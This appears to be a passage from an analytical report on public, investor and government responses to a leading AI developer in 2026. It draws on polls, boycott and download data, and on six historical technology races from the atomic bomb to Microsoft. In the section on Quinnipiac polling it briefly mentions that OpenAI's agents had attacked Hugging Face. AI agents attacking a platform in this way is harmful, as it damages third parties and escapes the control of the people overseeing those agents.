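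Investors can also lose confidence in every developer at once, as they did with biotechnology companies in 2000. In late October 2026, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at $1.4tn to $1.5tn. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4%. Buyers lowered their estimates to between $1.2tn and $1.3tn, although Anthropic's lead in revenue was the same as a week earlier.

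## How does the public respond?

Few people follow benchmark scores or quarterly revenue, so a lead can change public opinion only if news of it reaches people. American surveys from 2026 suggest that little of it does. Opinion of AI has worsened since 2022, but the changes rarely coincide with one developer pulling ahead.

### Who do people think is ahead?

*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 about which companies they had heard of. It included a fictional company, Moros, to catch careless answers, and only 1.8% claimed to know it. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults which AI tools they had heard of and which they had used in the past 30 days.

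The table below adds two more results. The polling company YouGov asked recent users of generative AI which tool they preferred, according to Agile Brand Guide's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026). *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) includes figures from the pollster Morning Consult on whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing".

| Developer (product) | Heard of the company, March | Heard of the product, June | Used the product in past 30 days, June | Prefer the product, August | Trust / distrust / no opinion, March–April |
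|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 74% | 90% | 45% | 34% | 32% / 23% / 44% |
| Google (Gemini) | 96% | 83% | 46% | 18% | 38% / 15% / 47% |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 47% | 51% | 9% | 6% | 17% / 9% / 73% |
| xAI (Grok) | 15% | 51% | 8% | Outside the top five | About 9% / 11% / 80% |
| DeepSeek | 42% | 31% | 3% | Outside the top five | 16% / 16% / 68% |

By June Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in revenue, but fewer than one American in ten had recently used Claude, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Nearly three-quarters of Americans had no opinion on whether to trust the company. Among those with an opinion, about 65% trusted it, compared with 58% for OpenAI and 72% for Gemini.

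Figures from different surveys are hard to compare. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) put ChatGPT at 44% in February, close to Verasight's figure, but Gemini at 24%. Verasight's figure for Gemini four months later was about twice that, though Gemini's use probably did not double in that time. Verasight surveys people who regularly take online surveys, and some may have counted the AI answers in Google's search results as Gemini use.

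These surveys asked which companies people knew, used or trusted, not which one was ahead. Pollsters have, however, asked which country is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans say by three to one that China is more advanced in AI than the United States, though many are unsure. In 2025 Gallup found that 22% thought the United States was falling behind and 12% thought it was moving ahead. On Epoch's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. If most people who give an answer name the wrong country, few can be reacting to a two-point change between Anthropic and OpenAI.

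Many people knew little about even a dramatic government action against one developer. On 18 and 19 June, about a week after the export order against Anthropic, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide whether "the model" was safe. Thirty per cent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation.

### Opinion before and after the main episodes

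The clearest change in public opinion followed the release of ChatGPT. Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, but had risen to 52% by August 2023.

ChatGPT's popularity was only one possible cause. Those eight months also included the release of GPT-4, the letter calling for a pause, and a public warning from Altman, Amodei and Hassabis that AI might cause human extinction. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI was also growing, from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

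Answers to the same question barely changed after DeepSeek released R1. The share who were more concerned was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025, five months after the release. A brief reaction could have come and gone in between. All the surveys on whether China leads were taken after R1's release, so they cannot show whether R1 created that belief.

Quinnipiac University's polls come closest to a before-and-after test of how Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the incidents of summer 2026 affected public opinion. In March, a week before the Mythos announcement, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53% at the end of September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).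 By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of several developers had called for slower progress.

So opinion worsened in the year before these events and then stayed level through them. The question doesn't capture every worry, because someone can fear a catastrophe without expecting AI to make their own day worse. But answers about speed look similar. In February, about two-thirds of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (The Next Web, 2026). In late September, 64% told AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre, that it was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

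Opinion of AI improved in one poll series. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. This is one month's change in one poll, so it may be partly chance.

Comparing different questions can make it look as if the incidents caused a wave of fear:

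- In May, 20% told Morning Consult that there was a real risk of AI companies' products ending human civilisation.
- In September, 63% told Politico that there was a real possibility of AI destroying humanity.
- In October, 33% told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that there was a high risk of extinction.

Morning Consult listed the statement among many that people could agree with, a format that usually produces low figures. Politico asked about a possibility, and the October poll asked about a high risk. These differences could explain most of the apparent rise and fall.

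None of these polls measured trust in OpenAI both before and after the Hugging Face attack. Morning Consult asks about the main AI brands every day, but its published figures stop in April. In them, average trust in ten leading AI brands peaked in October 2025 and then fell, which Laughlin links to layoffs, mental-health incidents involving chatbots, and deepfakes. Only Gemini gained much over the year to April. Net trust in it (the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it) rose by six points, while Anthropic's rose by 1.4 and OpenAI's fell by 2.2. Trust in Gemini rose steadily throughout the year, so Google's brief lead in Epoch's index cannot explain the whole gain.

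Even after the summer's incidents, 52% of respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

### Downloads and searches

App charts and search data respond much faster than polls, but they mostly measure curiosity. App charts count only recent downloads, which favours newcomers. Google publishes search interest on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the term's peak in the chosen period. Someone who looks up how to delete ChatGPT raises its search score as much as someone who wants to try it.

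A high app-store ranking does not always lead to lasting use. Seventeen months after DeepSeek's chatbot topped the American iPhone chart, Verasight found that 3% of Americans had used it in the past month, and Morning Consult found that as many distrusted it as trusted it. Bans on government devices and newer competitors may have contributed to the low use, but many people who downloaded it in January 2025 were probably just curious.

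### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The largest consumer action against a single developer targeted OpenAI in early 2026. A campaign called QuitGPT had begun with complaints about political donations, according to Barrientos in *Anthropic’s Claude Hits #1 as ChatGPT Boycott Claims First Major Tech Scalp*. On 27 February, OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon, which was then punishing Anthropic for its limits on military use.

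On the Saturday, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Kara Lee, 2026), a post for the app-data company Sensor Tower. The usual daily change over the previous month was 9%, Futurism reported. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store grew by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

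Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on the same day. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reported that the app also ranked first in six other countries, including Canada and Germany, and had climbed more than 20 places on the American chart since 22 February.

These percentages do not measure how many people left. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so uninstalls could quadruple for a day and still involve a tiny share of them. Claude also had advantages besides politics. The data company Similarweb estimated that Claude's American downloads that week were about 20 times their January level, and said that wider interest in AI tools might explain part of this. Another estimate put Saturday's growth at only 88%, so Claude's downloads had probably already risen a lot before OpenAI's deal. The Pentagon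 dispute had been in the news all week, and Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl that month.

The download figures cover only a few days, so surveys are the best evidence of how long the effect lasted. Pew finished its survey on 23 February, five days before the surge, and found that 6% of American adults used Claude and 44% used ChatGPT. In June, Verasight found 9% and 45%. The apparent rise for Claude is too small to trust, given how much the two surveys' figures for Gemini differed. The boycott brought Claude new users but did not visibly shrink ChatGPT, whose weekly users worldwide grew by half in the year to November.

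It may have had a longer effect on reputation. In May, the Axios Harris Poll 100, which surveys the reputations of America's most visible companies, ranked Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). But Anthropic was new to the list that year (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier rank to compare. The ranking also reflects only the views of people who know the company, and much of the country doesn't know Anthropic.

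Some people probably first heard of Anthropic because of the dispute. Two weeks after the surge, Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of the company, twice the gap for OpenAI. Party loyalty also affected how people rated OpenAI. Republicans scored its reputation one point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The difference for Anthropic was one point.

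### One company or AI in general?

The boycott was a reaction to what OpenAI did rather than to its lead. Trust in ChatGPT varies widely between countries, although the product holds much the same position in most of them. Morning Consult found net trust of 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. Over the year to April 2026, trust rose in most of the countries tracked but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia. National attitudes to technology and institutions seem to matter more than ChatGPT's rank.

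Opinions of AI companies also vary with how often people use AI. In Britain, 59% of people had an unfavourable view of AI companies in general, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. Among people who never use AI, 76% did, while daily users were more often favourable than not. The survey cannot show whether using AI makes people like the companies or liking them makes people use AI.

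Opposition to data centres is also aimed at the industry as a whole. About two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones in an October 2026 poll, and a larger share opposed building them in their own communities, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Opponents' reasons include electricity prices, water use and noise, which do not depend on which company's models the data centre runs.

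Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states and $64bn of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, fought a site for OpenAI's Stargate project, but OpenAI was not the only target. Google withdrew a plan in Indianapolis in September 2025, and Microsoft dropped one in Caledonia, Wisconsin, the next month. Campaigners in Memphis threatened to sue xAI over the gas turbines powering its data centre there. None of Google, Microsoft and xAI led in both revenue and test scores at the time, and xAI led in neither.

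Residents who oppose a data centre often do not know which company will use it, because developers may apply under a code name and require local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against "Project Blue", a data centre intended for Amazon, according to county records. The number of data centres a company builds explains local opposition better than whether it leads in AI, because the companies that build the most affect the most neighbours.

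### Slow down, or stay ahead of China?

Most Americans want AI developers to go more slowly. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. 14% would keep the current pace and 5% would speed up. But the answers change when pollsters mention the downsides of slowing down or the rival who might benefit.

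| Poll | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Which of four paces is best, from stopping to speeding up | 77% stop or slow down |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Whether to have stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead | A majority for stricter rules |
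| Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind | Split |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | How important it is for the government to compete with China on AI | Slightly under half "extremely" or "very" |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Whether competing with China on AI is important | 69% important |

The Fox News question, which Balara (2025) reported in *Fox News Poll*, gave a benefit of each option but no downsides. Politico's question, described by Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, included the possible downsides of slowing, and support for slowing was lower, at around half. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also mentioned the downside but still found majority support for caution. Its question was about rules, however, and people can support stricter rules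 without wanting progress to stop.

The last two rows differ mainly in which answers the pollsters counted. AP-NORC's figure covers the two strongest answers, while Quinnipiac's 69% probably includes people who said competing with China was "somewhat" important. Together, they suggest that many Americans care about the race with China but few put it first. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, far more than said this about competing with China. Similarly, in Verasight's June poll, 46% were very concerned about AI systems that humans could not control or shut down, and 25% about falling behind China.

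*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Party affects people's answers more when the question involves China. In Politico's poll, Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the American lead.

Questions about regulation can also exaggerate support. In Verasight's survey, 89% backed independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release, but respondents did not have to weigh this against any drawback and could not answer "don't know". When Verasight asked who should have the final say in safety disputes and allowed people to be unsure, 49% chose the government, 15% the companies and 35% neither. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory safety standards beat every alternative offered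 to 1,007 likely voters. The institute campaigns for regulation and chose the alternatives, so its result is weaker evidence than Quinnipiac's.

Verasight tested whether naming a proposal's sponsor affects support for it. It described a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told a random half of respondents that the sponsor was Senator Bernie Sanders and the rest that it was "a Senator". Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it. The difference is about as large as chance alone could produce, and smaller than the effect of mentioning the possible downsides of a slowdown.

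Supporting a slowdown does not mean supporting the leaders who proposed it. In a June Verasight poll, taken before Amodei published his plan, 43% said AI companies designed their regulatory proposals mainly to benefit themselves and block competition, while 9% said mainly to protect the public. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% wanted development to slow or stop and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least half of Americans held both views.

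## What happened in earlier technology races when one side visibly led?

Companies and governments responded to visible technological leads long before AI. In three well-documented cases the rivals were states: the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and Japan's dominance of memory chips in the 1980s. The other three centred on companies: IBM in computers, Celera in the race to read the human genome, and Microsoft in PC software.

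### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. The world learned of the lead when American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but outsiders could not tell how large it was. Even American planners did not know. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that one military plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

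Stalin launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers. Soviet scientists had already been working on a bomb during the war, with help from spies inside the American project, but Hiroshima made the work a much higher priority. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved them one to two years. Britain, an American ally, also restarted its own project.

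In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime science, predicted that the American atomic lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted international agreements to prevent a secret arms race, and their thinking shaped an unusual American offer. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan, which would have given an international authority a worldwide monopoly on most of the important areas of atomic energy.

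Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic weapons to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added a provision that a country caught breaking the rules could not use a Security Council veto to escape punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked. Gromyko's required it to give them up before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. That December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

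Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. Critics of Amodei's pacing proposal made a similar complaint eighty years later. But better terms would probably not have changed the Soviet decision. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have stopped building his own bomb, and a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted no outside interference in its policies. Zaidi and Dafoe write that American officials had also lost hope in the plan by mid-1946, and they think it had more than enough reasons to fail.

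American public opinion about the atomic bomb was inconsistent. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although about 90% expected other countries to build one soon. By October 1947, about 60% thought the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity, nearly two years before its first test.

The CIA underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the agency's analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, the agency's director later said it had been wrong by only a few months. That was roughly fair for the earliest date, but the most probable date was almost four years too late.

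The analysts assumed that Soviet engineers would soon run short of uranium because the United States and Britain had taken control of the richest ore outside the Soviet Union and restricted exports of processing equipment. A source in East Germany had reported that a factory was making 30 tons a month of purified calcium, used to extract uranium metal, and shipping it east. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The factory's output could have yielded as much as 60 tons of uranium a month, but the analysts trusted their old estimates of Soviet ore instead. Soviet engineers were using poor ore, including some from deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about. Restricting a rival's supplies can slow it down and still leave the leader overconfident, and American limits on chip sales to China carry the same risk.

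The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, close to what Bush and Conant had predicted. In January 1950 Harry Truman ordered work on a far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own version nine months later.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 183 pounds, while the first American satellite was supposed to weigh 3.5 pounds, according to Launius's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*. Radio operators around the world could hear its signal. The rocket mattered more to the military than the satellite did, because it was the type the Soviet Union had tested in August as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021). Such a missile could carry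 a nuclear warhead to America.

The first American attempt to match Sputnik exploded on the launch pad in December 1957. The army then put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958, 119 days after the Soviet launch. In February the government created the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, according to *Sputnik Moments*. That summer Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, and in September Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and science teaching.

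Spending rose quickly. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, had $49.5m in fiscal 1958 and $132.9m a year later, according to NSF figures. The NSF's history credits Sputnik for the increase. NASA's budget grew from $331m in fiscal 1959 to $5.25bn in 1965, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*.

Most of NASA's growth came after another Soviet success, Yuri Gagarin's flight into orbit in April 1961. Its budget rose from $964m in fiscal 1961 to $3.67bn two years later. Six weeks after Gagarin's flight, John F. Kennedy proposed landing on the Moon. He also had another reason to want a success, because an invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles had failed five weeks before his proposal.

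Sputnik also helped people advance plans they already had. Carl Elliott, an Alabama congressman, was holding hearings on education when he heard about the launch. A former aide told WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that Elliott called it "our chance to do something". A Senate committee clerk suggested presenting the education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Education Act of 1958* refers to a "present emergency".

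Historians disagree about how much Sputnik alarmed the American public. Launius writes of "hysteria" and a "Pearl Harbor" effect, but polls from the time suggest less alarm. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), the record of an expert seminar, cites a poll in which 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. In Baltimore about 17% of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and that share barely changed after weeks of news coverage.

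The social psychologist Donald Michael told a seminar that any trauma over Sputnik had occurred in Washington, where politicians judged the public mood by what newspapers wrote. Bunk's *Sputnik Launch 60 Years Ago Was Slow to Resonate With Americans* (2017) reports that a Smithsonian curator likewise called claims of immediate panic "hyperbolic". Several of the polls covered only one city or state, but their results are consistent, and they are better evidence than later memories. About half of Americans noticed that the United States was behind, and most of those who did were not very worried.

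The launch also made it easier to believe in a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. Air Force analysts claimed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of ICBMs, while CIA analysts put the number at a dozen at most. Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the actual number as four. Democrats attacked Eisenhower over this "missile gap", and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The head of the CIA briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles that July, but American spy planes had not photographed all of the Soviet Union, so he could still accept the Air Force's estimate.

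Spy satellites gave the United States a clearer picture of Soviet missile forces. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) describes its findings as better supported than those of any earlier estimate. Once in office, Kennedy's team learned that the United States was, if anything, ahead, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. His administration still expanded the US missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In mid-1964 the Soviet Union had an estimated 205 to 235 ICBM launchers, according to a document published by the State Department.

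The Soviet lead in satellites lasted four months, and the first American orbited the Earth ten months after Gagarin. American share prices fell in the weeks after Sputnik, but a recession had begun in August 1957, so investors' response to the launch is hard to isolate. A few years later, investors were paying high prices for shares in almost any new company with an electronic-sounding name.

### Japanese memory chips

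Japan built its lead in memory chips over several years. American companies invented dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chip that holds the data a computer is working on, and made most of the world's supply in the 1970s. From 1976 to 1979, the Japanese government and five electronics companies shared the cost of research into the next generation of chips. Japanese companies then took about 70% of the market for the 64-kilobit DRAM in the early 1980s, and by 1986 they sold roughly three-quarters of all DRAMs. Competitors could follow this in sales figures. American customers could also compare quality, because Hewlett-Packard had reported in 1980 that Japanese chips failed less often.

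Most American DRAM producers gave up, a clear example of the discouragement effect. Intel, which had introduced the first successful DRAM, left the business in 1985 to concentrate on processors. By the following year Texas Instruments and Micron were almost the only American companies still selling DRAMs to others.

The industry also asked Washington for help. In 1985 its trade association complained that Japan kept foreign chips out, and Micron accused Japanese companies of dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. In September 1986 Japan agreed to stop the dumping. In a confidential side letter, it also acknowledged that the United States expected foreign companies to have 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years. Ronald Reagan decided that Japan was not complying, and in April 1987 he put 100% tariffs on about $300m of Japanese goods.

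The agreement contributed to a sharp rise in DRAM prices, as did recovering demand. American computer makers paid more, and the Japanese chipmakers that the agreement was meant to restrain earned large profits.

In 1987 fourteen American companies formed Sematech, a consortium for research into chip manufacturing. The Pentagon paid about half the cost, roughly $100m a year. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) that its members then spent about $300m a year less on research than they otherwise would have. The members probably saved money by no longer duplicating one another's work, but Sematech did not produce the increase in total research effort that its supporters had promised.

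The United States regained first place in total chip sales in 1993, mostly by selling processors and other specialised designs. It had reacted most strongly to Japan's lead in DRAM memory chips, but South Korea ended that lead in the late 1990s, after about fifteen years. South Korea's largest producer, Samsung, had entered the memory business in the 1980s with a design licensed from Micron.

American opinion of Japan worsened during the 1980s. In a 1989 Harris poll for *Business Week*, about two-thirds of Americans called Japanese economic power a bigger threat than the Soviet military. Chips were only one grievance, along with cars, the trade deficit and Japanese purchases of American property. In 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers because a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools useful for making quieter submarines.

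### IBM

IBM led the computer industry for about three decades from the 1950s. In the 1960s it had around 70% of the market for mainframes, the large machines that companies and governments used. The press called its main competitors the seven dwarfs. Two of them, General Electric and RCA, were large companies with other businesses that abandoned mainframes around 1970. Control Data instead sued IBM and settled in 1973 on terms that included buying an IBM subsidiary cheaply.

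The Justice Department sued IBM for monopolisation in January 1969, on the last working day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency. The trial did not begin until 1975, and in January 1982 Reagan's antitrust chief, William Baxter, dropped the case as "without merit". The two sides had argued mainly over which products belonged in the market. IBM's share looked overwhelming if the market contained only mainframes, but much smaller if it included minicomputers and other equipment that customers could buy instead.

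Franklin Fisher, IBM's main economic witness, argued in *Folded, Spindled, and Mutilated* (1983) that the company had won customers with better products. The antitrust suit may still have changed IBM's behaviour. Five months after the government filed it, IBM said it would sell software separately from its machines, which helped an independent software industry grow.

France objected to depending on foreign technology, rather than to IBM's market share. In the mid-1960s the American government refused to let Control Data sell France a supercomputer for nuclear weapons research. General Electric had also just taken control of Bull, the main French computer maker. France responded in 1966 with a state programme, the Plan Calcul, which never produced a serious competitor to IBM. After losing access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, European officials also argued that a country that depends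 on foreign technology can lose it overnight.

IBM's competitors joined forces against it most openly over personal computers. IBM had built its 1981 PC mostly from standard parts, and other companies copied it. In April 1987 IBM introduced the Micro Channel, a patented way of connecting add-on cards to a PC. Existing cards did not fit, and competitors had to pay IBM royalties to use the design. In September 1988 nine of them, including Compaq, Hewlett-Packard and Tandy, announced their own standard, EISA, which accepted the old cards.

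The EISA group meets all the conditions for balancing. Its members sold fewer PCs than IBM, they left IBM out, and without IBM's Micro Channel they would have had little reason to act together. But IBM had outsold each of them for years without provoking an alliance. They joined forces when it tried to take back control of a design they all depended on. Intel's PCI replaced both standards in the 1990s, but EISA helped stop IBM from regaining control.

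Investors and business leaders admired IBM well into its decline. It was the most valuable American company for much of the 1980s and topped *Fortune* magazine's first four annual surveys of the most admired companies. In 1993 it lost $8.1bn.

### The race for the human genome

Celera's lead over the Human Genome Project was a forecast, because the company had not yet read any human DNA when it was announced. Governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded the project, which had begun in 1990 and planned to finish reading human DNA in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a new company, soon called Celera, that would do it in three years for perhaps $300m. Outsiders took the plan seriously because Venter's institute had been the first to read the whole genome of a bacterium, and Perkin-Elmer was about to sell a much faster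 reading machine.

Celera broke the entire genome into small fragments, read them and relied on computers to put them in order. The public laboratories first divided the genome into large sections whose positions they knew, then read each section in fragments, which was slower but made the pieces easier to assemble.

Within days of the announcement, the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding for the British part of the project. That autumn the public project brought its finishing date forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft up to spring 2000. The public laboratories bought many of the same new machines that Celera used, so Perkin-Elmer profited from both sides of the race, much as Nvidia does in AI.

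The two sides also wanted different rules on access to their data. The public laboratories published theirs within about a day, while Celera planned to sell access to its database and apply for patents on some genes. Celera could therefore use the public laboratories' results without letting them use its own.

On 14 March 2000 Bill Clinton and Tony Blair said that raw human genome data should be freely available to scientists. They also supported patents on gene-based inventions, so the statement changed no law, but an early White House briefing had led reporters to believe it would restrict patents. Celera's shares fell about 21% that day and the Nasdaq index about 4%. If Celera normally moved twice as much as the index, the market's fall left about 13 percentage points of Celera's unexplained. Even that probably overstates the statement's effect, because biotechnology shares had become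 extremely expensive and the Nasdaq had peaked four days earlier. Celera had just sold more than $900m of new shares at the high price.

The race ended in an arranged tie. Ari Patrinos, an Energy Department official, hosted private talks at his home between Venter and Francis Collins, the head of the American public project. On 26 June 2000 the two stood beside Clinton at the White House and announced two unfinished drafts of the human genome. The public laboratories completed their version in April 2003.

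Celera's lead, if it ever had one, lasted no more than two years. Its business did not survive competition from free data, and in 2005 it gave its own data away. The economist Heidi Williams found in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) that Celera's restrictions did lasting harm. Genes that Celera had sequenced first and placed under those restrictions later attracted 20% to 30% less research and product development. The contest mattered to scientists and investors, but there is little sign that most people cared who finished first.

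### Microsoft

In the 1990s Microsoft's operating systems ran on more than 90% of PCs. Competitors had complained about the company for years, but they acted together only after it moved against Netscape, which made the most popular web browser. Microsoft feared that programmers would write software for the browser instead of for Windows, so it gave its own browser away, built it into Windows and pressed PC makers not to promote Netscape's.

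In 1996 Netscape's lawyer, Gary Reback, sent the Justice Department a long complaint about Microsoft. Two years later Netscape, Sun, Oracle and others paid for a lobbying group called ProComp. It hired Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate in 1996, and Robert Bork, a former judge whose writing had persuaded courts to apply antitrust law more narrowly. Apple sided with Microsoft instead. It was short of money in 1997 and had few alternatives, so it accepted a $150m investment from Microsoft and made Microsoft's browser the default on its computers.

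The Justice Department and twenty states sued Microsoft on 18 May 1998. American law allows a company to have a monopoly that it won with a better product, so the government had to show that Microsoft had used unfair means to gain or keep its monopoly. The trial therefore concentrated on the company's contracts and internal emails. Franklin Fisher, who had defended IBM, testified for the government. He argued that Microsoft's market share was hard to challenge because customers wanted the system with the most programs, and programmers wrote for the system with the most customers.

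The trial judge found against Microsoft in April 2000 and ordered its break-up that June. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but cancelled the break-up. Under a settlement in November 2001, Microsoft had to give other software companies technical information about Windows and stop punishing PC makers that promoted competing products.

Microsoft's shares fell about 14% on the first trading day of April 2000, when a judge ruled that it had broken antitrust law. *DOS Kapital* (Bittlingmayer and Hazlett, 2000) studied earlier steps in the investigation and found that shares in other computer companies also tended to fall when enforcement advanced. If investors had expected competitors to gain, those shares should have risen. But many of the companies sold products that depended on Windows, so their investors may have worried about harm to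 a partner. More Americans sided with Microsoft than with the Justice Department in Gallup's polls during the trial.

The lawsuit came too late for Netscape, which AOL agreed to buy in November 1998. Windows stayed on more than 90% of PCs for another decade. Microsoft's lead mattered less only when people began using phones for much of what they had done on PCs.

### What the six cases have in common

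| Case | What outsiders saw | Rivals' response | Governments' response | Investors and the public | How long the lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Two destroyed cities, but not the size of the stockpile | Soviet crash programme | Failed offer of international control | No private investors, and a public that wanted secrecy but doubted it would work | 4 years |
| Sputnik | A satellite and its radio signal | The rival was the US government | New agencies, an education law, and more spending on space and missiles | Unclear market effect, and less panic than legend suggests | 4 months for satellites |
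| Japanese DRAMs | Sales and failure rates | Most American makers left, and fourteen chip companies formed Sematech | Trade agreement, tariffs and research money | Wide hostility to Japan, only partly over chips | About 15 years |
| IBM | Market share | Some left, some sued, and nine PC makers set their own standard | A 13-year US antitrust case and French subsidies | Admiration until the losses of the 1990s | About 30 years in mainframes |
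| Celera | A plan and a new machine | Public project cut years from its timetable | More research money, then a statement on access | Celera's shares fell 21% in a day, and the public had little at stake | Under 2 years, ending in a tie |
| Microsoft | Share of PCs | Lobbying and complaints, or a deal with Microsoft | Antitrust suit and settlement | Computer shares fell with Microsoft's, and the public leaned its way | Over 20 years on PCs |

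The strongest responses usually followed a particular event or action. IBM had dominated computing for more than a decade before the 1969 suit, and the PC makers united against it only when it demanded royalties on a new design. Microsoft's treatment of Netscape gave its competitors their best argument against it. Gagarin's flight did far more to increase NASA's budget than the Soviets' gradual gains in experience in space. The Japanese chip case fits this pattern less well, because American companies complained as much about lost sales as about dumping, and their complaints grew with Japan's market share.

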